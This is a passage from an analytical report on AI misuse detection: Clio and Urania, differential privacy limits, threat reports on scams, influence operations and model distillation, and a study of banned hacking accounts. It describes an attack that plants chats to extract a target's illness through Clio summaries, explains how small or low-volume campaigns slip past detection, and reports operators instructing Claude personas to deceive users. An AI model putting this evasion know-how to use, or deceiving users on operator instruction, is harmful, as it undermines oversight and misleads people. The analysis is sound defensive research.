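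The reply is convincing about identities, since a published cluster on dream interpretation exposes nobody and only the safety runs are linked to accounts. But information can still pass from research runs to safety runs. When a research run turns up violations of the rules, Anthropic's standard practice is to share the aggregated results with its Safeguards team. These results name no one, but the team can use them to decide what to search for in a run that is linked to accounts. A user whose conversation enters a research sample may thus contribute anonymously to a later investigation of similar users.

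The limits on what Anthropic analyses can also change. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues said that not analysing usage by location was one of Clio's protections against misuse, and they left business customers out of their published results. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Economic Index* broke down Claude.ai usage by more than 150 countries and every US state, and added anonymised data from businesses that use Anthropic's API. Both sets of data are still aggregates, and Anthropic may not have used Clio for the geographical figures.

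Outsiders can use the published clusters to test the research side, as the Imperial specialists did. But for the safety side, Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts staff examine after finding a suspicious cluster, how many of those accounts belong to innocent users, or how many users successfully contest a removal.

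## Urania: what a mathematical privacy guarantee rules out

Clio's privacy layers did well in Anthropic's tests, but tests can't prove that the next report will reveal nothing about anyone. Six months after Clio, Google researchers published *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system for the same job whose privacy they could prove. The paper mentions detecting violations of safety policies as one possible use. Its guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much a report can reveal about any one conversation, and therefore how much the report can count as evidence against the user who had that conversation.

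### What epsilon limits

A differentially private system adds randomness to its results, so the same data can produce different reports. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A system M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set E of possible reports,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

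Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is 1.04 when ε is 0.04, 2.72 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Suppose, for example, that 40 conversations mention a subject, and the system publishes a noisy count, which is 40 plus a random whole number that can be positive or negative. Each step away from zero makes that random number less likely by a factor of e^ε. One more conversation on the subject would raise the true count to 41. Every number the system might publish would be one step nearer to the true count or one step further away, so its probability would change by a factor of exactly e^ε, the most the guarantee permits. With ε = 1, the noise is two or less in either direction about 93% of the time.

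Two general properties make larger systems possible. If a system publishes several private results about the same data, their epsilons add up. Nothing computed from a private result alone can weaken the guarantee, so a language model that writes the final text from such results doesn't have to be trusted to keep secrets.

### From chats to keywords to summaries

Urania starts much as Clio does. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and a second model converts the sentence into an embedding. Urania then runs a private version of k-means, which adds noise while computing the cluster centres and outputs only the centres. Urania internally assigns each conversation to the cluster with the nearest centre.

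Next, Urania adds noise to each cluster's size and drops the cluster if the result falls below a threshold. It samples conversations from the remaining clusters, and a model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent words. A model then writes the cluster's title and description from those words alone.

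Clio's equivalent model reads summaries of individual chats, so private details or hidden instructions in a chat can reach it. In Urania, each chat can add at most five words from the list to a noisy count.

The keyword list also needs protection, because a rare word could expose the person who used it. Liu and colleagues either build the list from public chats or select words privately, which adds to ε. The total ε for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the list is 5 for the strictest setting in their main tests and 17 for the loosest.

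### How much detail survives

Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version without a formal privacy guarantee and ran it and Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries, and had a language model choose between the two systems' summaries of the same conversation.

| Total ε | Share of topics recovered | Evaluator preferred Urania |
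|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 64% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| No noise | 90.7% | not reported |

The last row shows that writing from keywords reduces coverage relatively little and that the noise causes most of the loss. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at the loosest setting and about 300 at the strictest.

The evaluator's preference for Urania is weak evidence of quality, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the evaluator graded them separately. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice this loss of detail more than the evaluator model did.

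Urania did worse in a later test, which compared it with SHIP, a newer system developed at Google. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, gave an AI agent each system's output and asked it factual questions about the underlying WildChat conversations. The agent answered 6% to 7% correctly from Urania's output and 53% to 63% from SHIP's. SHIP sorts conversations into the categories that the analysts' questions require, then publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. The test favours SHIP because it was built to answer such questions and, like the reference answers, uses three levels of categories. Raising ε from 1 to 10 barely helped Urania, so its loose cluster descriptions probably lowered its score more than the noise did.

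Liu and colleagues also tested for leakage in 200 runs, each with 100 synthetic conversations. In half of the runs, one of the 100 was a sensitive conversation about health. They used a simple detector to guess from the summaries whether that conversation had been included. The detector scored 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the simplified Clio, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 200 runs, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the difference proves little. Urania also ran with ε = 21 in this test, which allows one conversation to change the probability of a given output by a factor of more than a billion, so the formal guarantee can't explain the good result.

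### Why a private report cannot justify a ban

Combined with Bayes' rule, the inequality limits how much a report can strengthen the case against an account. Suppose the guarantee covers everything an account has written, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and applies to replacing the account's chats with any others. Then, with all other accounts held fixed, a report can be at most 2.72 times as likely if this account's chats plan a fraud as if they are harmless. This likelihood ratio is the factor by which the report multiplies the odds that the account is malicious. If 1 account in 10,000 is malicious, a report can raise the probability that this one is to at most about 1 in 3,680.

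A single flag from the classifier in the earlier example multiplies the odds by 90. Reaching 90% confidence about an account from the same base rate requires multiplying the odds by about 90,000, which the guarantee permits only if ε is at least 11.4.

Urania's own privacy definition covers adding or removing data, so replacing guilty chats with innocent ones counts as one removal and one addition. This squares the factor by which the odds can rise. With ε = 1, the odds could rise 7.4-fold, which would bring the probability to about 1 in 1,350, still far too low to justify a ban.

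The same ε hardly affects a trend. When misuse doubled in the earlier example, the number of flagged accounts rose by 8,900, and publishing that number privately would typically change it by one or two. A provider could therefore use a private report to decide that fraud is rising, tighten a rule or retrain a classifier, but not to identify an offender.

This conclusion depends on a small ε. At Urania's strictest tested setting, the squared factor for a single conversation is about 22,000, which in principle allows the probability to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Its clustering step also uses a small δ, which allows rare exceptions to the limit. Actual reports probably reveal far less than these worst cases, but at such settings the theorem alone doesn't rule out strong evidence against someone.

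Google has since used much stricter settings. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04 and δ = 0. With these settings, even the squared factor is only 1.08. After excluding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, they still had about 800, on subjects such as birthday cards and floor plans.

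The guarantee limits only what an account's own chats add to the report. A private report might still reveal that a fraud ring relies on a particular prompt, and the provider could then search its ordinary logs for that prompt. The evidence against each account would come from those logs, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### One conversation or a whole account

Both Urania and the Gemini study protect single conversations. If someone has n conversations in the data, their effects can accumulate, and the permitted factor grows from e^ε to e^(nε). With ε = 1, ten conversations raise it from 2.72 to about 22,000. Even with ε = 0.04, it reaches about 55 for someone with 100 conversations. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the heaviest users, including automated spam accounts and people who use a chatbot all day at work.

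Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) provides it by capping each user's influence. Each conversation has at most one unit of weight, spread over a fixed list of topics. The system adds up a user's weights and, if they exceed a limit B, scales them down to total B before adding noise. With B = 3, a user with 300 conversations can add no more weight than a user with three.

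Because the topics are fixed in advance, results from different months can be compared to identify trends, which Urania's changing clusters don't allow. But a fixed list can't reveal kinds of misuse that aren't on it.

Systems can also protect whole users with a small ε in practice. Another Google system specifies "user-level ε=1" for the step that discovers which categories appear in the data, according to slides from 2026 hosted by USENIX, a computing association.

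### How small campaigns disappear

Noise that hides one person also hides a few people acting together. When Urania builds its keyword list from private chats, it includes a word only if the word's count, after noise is added, exceeds a threshold. The formula Liu and colleagues use gives a threshold of 55 if ε is 1, δ is 1 in 100,000 and each conversation supplies up to five words. A term distinctive to a scam then has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of making the list if it appears in 20 conversations, and is almost certain to make it if it appears in 100.

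A campaign of 20 chats stays hidden however much other traffic the provider collects, because the threshold is an absolute number of conversations rather than a share of the total. Even a term that passes the threshold may disappear when a language model cuts the list to about 200 words, because the model is instructed to favour common terms.

Capping each user's influence can also hide operations that stand out by their volume, such as the accounts Anthropic caught reselling access to Claude.

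SHIP partly compensates by having a model suggest categories that the private selection may have missed. This can restore categories for familiar kinds of misuse, but the model is unlikely to suggest one for a new scam. SHIP also did poorly at following conversations that moved through many topics, so it would probably miss misuse that is visible only in the order of a user's requests.

### Choosing between proof and detail

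Heuristic layers such as Clio's keep much of this detail, but a determined attacker can sometimes get past all of them. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio by planting chats designed to join a target's cluster and make its summary reveal the target's illness. Knowing the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness in 17% of cases when Clio ran on Claude models and 65% when it ran on Qwen models. When they named an illness, they were nearly always right. These runs covered about 1,000 chats. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the recovery rate for Claude models fell to 2%. Clio's automated auditor checked 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted an illness, and it approved all of them.

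Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the extracted illnesses were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. With ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. So noise can help in practice even when ε is too large for a meaningful guarantee, but it doesn't help reliably.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, partly because it publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards. According to its appendix, an attacker would have to plant chats without knowing when to plant them or what the study's question was. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. Whether Clio's layers are enough therefore depends on what an attacker knows, whereas a differential privacy guarantee holds regardless of that knowledge.

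The formal guarantee seems the better choice for published statistics, since readers can't inspect the data and broad patterns are usually enough. It is the wrong tool for finding offenders, because that requires small clusters that can be traced back to accounts, as in Clio's safety runs. A report precise enough to identify a fraudster from one account's chats could expose an innocent user in the same way.

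Urania also leaves the original chats with the provider, which can still search them by other means. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that also prevents such searches. Phones encrypt their data before uploading it, and only approved software running in protected hardware can decrypt it. Outsiders can check which software is approved. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through indirect signs such as processing times. Analysts can ask the language model that reads the uploads any question, but they receive only noisy totals, so even a question designed to single out one upload would not reveal its contents.

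## Campaigns visible only across accounts: scams, influence operations and model copying

An investigator looking for a scam ring needs to see what is distinctive about individual accounts, which differential privacy hides. The investigator also has to work out which accounts belong together, because each conversation may look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of dating apps that used Claude to play most of the people on them. Users in the United States paid to send messages, and about three in four of the profiles they saw were Claude personas instructed never to reveal that they were automated. The personas handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Their instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor how the operators made money was visible in any single exchange.

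Anthropic linked the accounts to one operation and banned them, including those held by the operator's employees. Companies describe such investigations in threat reports, which they publish after closing the accounts. These reports are the main public record of how companies go from finding a pattern across accounts to acting against the account holders.

### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes six steps followed by the team behind the dating-app case. The team detects suspicious activity through its own tools, Anthropic's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. It investigates what the actor was doing and how, and attributes the activity to someone where the evidence allows. It then bans the accounts, uses what it has learned to strengthen the company's classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and shares relevant findings with governments,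 other investigators and the public.

To ban a network of accounts, an AI company has to show that they have a common operator and that the operation breaks its rules. It has to know who the operator is only if it wants to publicly name the company or government responsible. Naming the wrong one can do more damage than wrongly cutting off a customer's service, because a named company may lose its reputation and face sanctions.

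Anthropic sometimes tries to identify who runs a group of accounts before it bans any of them. When it suspects that a rival is copying its models through resold access, it tries to trace the accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole network instead of closing accounts one by one. Some accounts presumably stay open during the investigation.

OpenAI's reports from the summer of 2026 describe similar work but don't divide it into numbered steps. They cover how the investigation started, how sure the company is about the actor's location, what it did about the accounts and how many people the operation reached. In its hacking cases, Anthropic instead tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm actors did with AI than they would have done without it. Uplift helps a company decide which safeguards to improve, while reach is more useful for judging how serious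 an operation was.

### A scam operation in Cambodia

The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, began with a lead from WhatsApp. Such a lead can make a flag much more likely to be correct. Suppose that one in ten of the accounts a partner reports belongs to a scammer. A flag from the classifier in the earlier worked example multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 90, so a reported account that is also flagged has a 91% chance of being malicious, compared with 0.9% for a flagged account that nobody reported. This calculation assumes that the partner and the classifier err independently, which is more plausible when they look at different evidence.

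OpenAI saw ChatGPT users create and run fake dating profiles, investment experts and police identities. They wrote and translated messages to targets and generated images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. Some combined several kinds of fraud, for instance by starting a romance and then proposing an investment in cryptocurrency or gold. Other users did office work, such as drafting notices to staff and keeping records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. They also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in the Cambodian city of Poipet, promising flights, meals and visas.

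The outside evidence was WhatsApp's lead and public reporting that linked Poipet to scam compounds and human trafficking. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" originated in Cambodia and that the network was "likely" operating in or around Poipet, but it named no group or person. It banned the accounts but didn't say how many. It also shared information with other companies and the relevant authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the operators to return.

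OpenAI has only a rough estimate of the harm. It infers from the scammers' communications that they may have interacted with hundreds of targets. Users mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses and doesn't know the total. Scammers may exaggerate their success to their managers, and OpenAI would not see targets they approached without ChatGPT.

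The evidence is stronger against some of these accounts than against others. A user who forges a passport, or writes to a stranger demanding payment of a fictitious fine, has broken the rules whatever the other accounts were doing. The case for banning a user who only translated staff notices depends entirely on the link to the network, because the notices themselves are unobjectionable. Closing that account still seems proportionate, because the notices helped to run the fraud.

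Giving a user's details to the authorities would be harder to justify on the same evidence. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts, and the criminal liability of people whom traffickers had forced to work in scams. OpenAI says people who carry out scams can themselves be victims, and that it cannot determine the circumstances of everyone involved. The police might rescue a forced worker or prosecute them for fraud. OpenAI says it passed on "relevant indicators" but doesn't say whether these identified individuals.

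### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes a cluster of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The investigation started with AI-generated social media posts. In ChatGPT, the operators wrote in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told the model to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. OpenAI found the comments on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. One operator also produced German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at several countries and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what the channels were doing.

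Most of what OpenAI reports about the institute itself came from outside ChatGPT. The institute's website, registered in February 2025, published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's models had not generated the site's articles. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that the site had copied 34 from elsewhere. One article, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Another text called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", which suggests machine translation, since "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and other Slavic languages.

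OpenAI says the accounts very likely originated in Russia, where it doesn't allow access, so it had reason to close them regardless of what they had posted. OpenAI did not attribute the accounts to the Russian state or to any organisation. A handful of people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and in submitted articles, but OpenAI says it cannot determine how they, the institute and the accounts' operators were related.

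The institute rejected the allegations. It said it had deliberately chosen Israel and that it kept an open-access library of scholars' work with full source attribution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the institute's argument that third parties' use of its name or publications doesn't prove cooperation or a common purpose. That is fair, since strangers can promote a think tank without its knowledge. But replies that the operators generated in ChatGPT appeared on Substack under the institute's account, so whoever ran that account was probably working with them. An open-access library could explain why articles were copied, but not why they were credited to false authors.

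Outsiders have confirmed much of the deception on the website. For *International Burke Institute*, Šlerka (2026) spoke to Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, who had no idea that the site listed him as an expert. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with the institute, although it had posted one of her articles. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site also listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and that none of them had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner.

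None of these people could check who had used the ChatGPT accounts. Meta was better placed to investigate the operators because it could examine accounts on its own platforms. It disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram and, according to Šlerka, considers the institute part of a Russian operation. Brandt says Meta acted after reviewing information from OpenAI, so its conclusion isn't fully independent. Meta also reported something new, that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites.

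OpenAI judged the campaign's immediate impact to be limited. Typical posts received few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. On the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations in six categories by how far they spread, OpenAI put this one at the lower end of the third category, which covers operations on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. View counts may miss part of the effect, since Šlerka reports that the index and several of the institute's studies appeared in reputable media and academic texts.

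Some later accounts claim more than OpenAI did. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all 34 copied articles carried the wrong authors, but OpenAI says only that some did. The summary above Brandt's article says the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and an index. OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the institute on social media.

### How copying a model shows up in the traffic

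Distillation means training one AI model on another's outputs, usually to teach a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when another company does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese labs that want Claude's outputs have to get them through someone else's account or a fake one.

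Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report attributes new campaigns to seven labs and gives totals for five of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
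|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380, in connection with one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273, in connection with one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

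According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba saved Claude's written reasoning and used it to help train the company's Qwen models. They also used Claude to help with Alibaba's own AI research. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and collected Claude's answers for training.

A provider that looked only for unusually busy accounts would have missed much of this traffic. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through its 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 a day. At their peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged around 850 a day, which is heavy use but possible for a legitimate customer running automated coding tools.

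Individual prompts could look ordinary too. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data and complete reasoning. Many businesses might write something similar. Anthropic treated such prompts as evidence of model copying when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

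Anthropic used different kinds of evidence to support different parts of its accusation. In DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods, identical patterns and synchronised timing pointed to a common operator. Repetitive prompts about reasoning, coding and the use of software tools suggested that the operator was collecting training data. To identify the labs, Anthropic used technical records attached to the requests, which it says it traced to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

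The evidence about purpose is the weakest of these on its own. A university group that tests language models may also send thousands of similar coding problems and switch to each new model when it comes out. But it would normally have no reason to spread its work over hundreds of accounts with false identities.

### Why coordination is stronger evidence than content

Unrelated people often write similar prompts, but they rarely pay with the same card and send their requests at the same time. Suppose, as before, that 1 account in 10,000 is malicious. If half the malicious accounts and 1% of the innocent ones send a certain kind of prompt, sending it multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 50, but the probability is still only 0.5%. Now suppose that half the malicious accounts share a payment method and timing with hundreds of others, and that only 1 innocent account in 100,000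 does. This pattern multiplies the odds by 50,000, which raises the probability to 83%.

Operators also find it harder to avoid coordination than to vary the wording of their prompts. Someone who wants millions of answers has to obtain accounts in bulk, pay for them and divide the work among them, and each step can leave links between the accounts.

But the calculation depends on how often innocent accounts look coordinated. If 1 in 1,000 innocent accounts shows the same pattern because its owner bought access through a reseller, the pattern multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by only 500, and the probability drops from 83% to about 5%. The investigator therefore has to rule out a shared reseller before concluding that the accounts are coordinated.

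Even proof that one party controls many accounts doesn't establish wrongdoing, since an employer may manage hundreds of accounts for its staff. The AI company also has to show that the operation broke a rule. In the keyword spam that Clio found, the coordinated use of many accounts was itself the violation. In the distillation cases, Anthropic cites false identities, stolen payment details and violations of its ban on access from China, as well as the copying.

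### Who else a network can contain

The resellers who supply the labs also serve other customers. Anthropic's February disclosure describes one proxy network, a service that passes on its customers' requests through accounts it controls. The network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The fraud gave Anthropic good reason to close the accounts, but some of the people who lost access may only have wanted help with their work and may not have known how the reseller got its accounts. Counting all of the network's traffic as distillation would overstate the total, because it would include these people's requests.

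A shared supplier also makes it harder to tell which lab was responsible. After Anthropic banned the first pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, and some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic must therefore have divided the traffic between the labs somehow, but the September report doesn't describe the method in enough detail for an outsider to estimate how many exchanges Anthropic assigned to the wrong lab.

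In other cases, the account holder is a victim. Proxy services often use login details stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. One of Anthropic's hacking cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In that case, an attacker stole an organisation's AI access keys and used one for about three weeks to attack others. Cancelling the key would protect the organisation and the attacker's other targets, but permanently banning the organisation would punish it for a crime committed against it.

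Shared templates can also make unrelated users look coordinated. Coding assistants and other applications often attach the same instructions to every user's request, so thousands of strangers may send nearly identical text. An investigator has to remove the text the software added before comparing prompts. Students at one university may also look coordinated if they share a network address and a deadline.

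In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent customers exploited these routes most. Honest applicants now face more checks because of others' misuse, though this harms them much less than a mistaken ban would.

The customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded had another reason to object. They thought they were using a Chinese model, but their data went to Anthropic in the United States, and some of it later appeared, anonymised, in a public report. One customer, whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese army, had asked for an analysis of camera footage of a single person. Another, an engineer, exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. In the conversations that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed into Claude, Anthropic found names, email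 addresses and company data from hundreds of people. The labs were responsible for sending the data, but investigating them let Anthropic see data from people who had never agreed to its terms and could not have known that it might examine what they wrote.

### The dispute over distillation

China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations. On 9 September, it responded to a US government advisory on the subject, dismissing the allegations as groundless and calling distillation a common and essentially neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition.

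*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites two critics of Anthropic. Tian Feng, formerly dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer xAI, accused Anthropic of itself stealing training data on a massive scale. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had used without permission. Both critics have interests of their own, since the September report names SenseTime among the labs that used harvested Claude conversations, and xAI competes with Anthropic for customers.

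The argument that distillation is common doesn't rebut Anthropic's charge, because Anthropic calls the method legitimate and objects to the fake accounts and stolen cards. Musk's argument about hypocrisy doesn't rebut it either, since it could be correct even if every account in the report was fraudulent. Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang's request for comment when their article appeared in June.

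Other evidence supports the view that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing so, according to its story in the Deccan Chronicle, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The article also notes that distillation is not illegal, so evidence that the practice is widespread would not show that any particular lab used fraudulent accounts. US developers also build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, but the owners of those models released them for others to use, whereas Anthropic had tried to keep Chinese labs out.

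OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the online journal Just Security. This supports Anthropic's account because OpenAI was looking at its own traffic. But the two companies share information about distillation, so one may have drawn on the other's conclusions about who was responsible. The same uncertainty applies to the US advisory, which accused six Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that Anthropic's figures don't measure how widespread the practice is in China.

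### How reliable the reports are

Anthropic states at the start of its September report that the cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. They therefore don't show how common scams or influence operations are, or what evidence supports an average ban. Statistics on many bans, such as those Anthropic has published for hacking accounts, are better suited to those questions. The selection probably also makes investigators look more accurate than they are, because a company is unlikely to publish a case in which it closed a cluster of accounts and later found that they belonged to unconnected customers.

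The companies also benefit from what they report. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and supports US export controls on advanced chips. Its February disclosure argued that distillation strengthened the case for those controls. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). These interests give outsiders a reason to want to see the evidence, though they don't make it false.

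The June total is also hard to reconcile with the September report, which attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The report doesn't explain the difference. Traffic may have surged over the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing to the senators.

Attribution is the hardest part for outsiders to check, because the company keeps the decisive records, such as payments and connection data. Attribution may also be getting harder for the companies themselves. Anthropic says that AI now lets individuals run hacking operations that used to require skilled teams, so an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who was behind it. For this reason, Anthropic often qualifies the attributions in its case studies. It describes one espionage group's activity as "consistent with" that of a known Russian group, and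 the ShinyHunters operators as suspected affiliates who appeared to work separately.

Corroboration is strongest when another organisation has its own evidence. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the espionage group's methods of stealing information and delivering malware. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report described a campaign called "No Bell". The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reports that Meta took down 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages belonging to a network that had amplified the campaign's content. Meta also described the network as originating in Russia. In another case from OpenAI's report, the company banned accounts that it linked to the Russian project Rybar. Kohanets's *OpenAI Disrupts Russia-Linked ChatGPT Misuse* reports that OpenAI said at least some of the activity had likely originated in Russia. Rybar's output is public, but only OpenAI has the records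 that connect the project to the accounts.

Neither company gives an error rate for these cases. "Very likely" and "high confidence" describe how sure investigators were about an actor, not how many of the banned accounts belonged to it. Anthropic could be right that Alibaba ran a campaign and still have counted some ordinary customers as part of it. If it was wrong about 1% of the 25,000 accounts in its letter to the senators, it misjudged 250.

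Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to publish threat reports routinely, as social media companies do. Regular reports would give researchers and other companies more leads. But they would reveal little about mistaken bans unless they included how many accounts the company examined, how many it cleared and how many it later restored. Those figures are also missing for Clio.

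## What 832 banned accounts show about AI-assisted hacking

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Threat reports, by contrast, describe hand-picked cases. Guru, Moix and Klein used the records behind individual bans to study hackers as a group, and Anthropic then used the findings to improve its detectors.

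The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. It is hard to tell from this whether hackers became more dangerous, because the sample includes only those Anthropic caught.

### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team, then banned them. It banned other hackers in the same period, but Guru and colleagues included only the accounts with enough detail to work out the person's methods.

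Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods described in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue groups techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under 14 tactics, or aims. The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues consider the use of such an agent the mark of the most dangerous users.

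Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the malicious intent is, technical skill, outside intelligence about the person, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and the risk of the interface used |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or possible consequences |

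Claude itself graded technical skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.

Security specialists usually calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because multiplying would hide cases that defenders should know about, such as working malware that nobody has used yet. In another of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an attack program that can spread between computers. That user still gets a score despite having no malicious intent. The total therefore ranks cases by how much attention they deserve and can't be read as the probability that someone is an attacker.

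### What the banned users asked for

Most of the banned users wanted help preparing attacks. Guru and colleagues put 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) under malware development, a category they use broadly enough to include tools for managing many accounts automatically and for stopping websites from recognising a browser. About 65% of the users sought help with disguising files or code, 56% with collecting data from a computer, and 55% with disabling or evading security software.

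Far fewer accounts (54, or 6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. But Guru and colleagues give lateral movement one of the highest weights in their scoring, so the scoring itself may explain part of this link.

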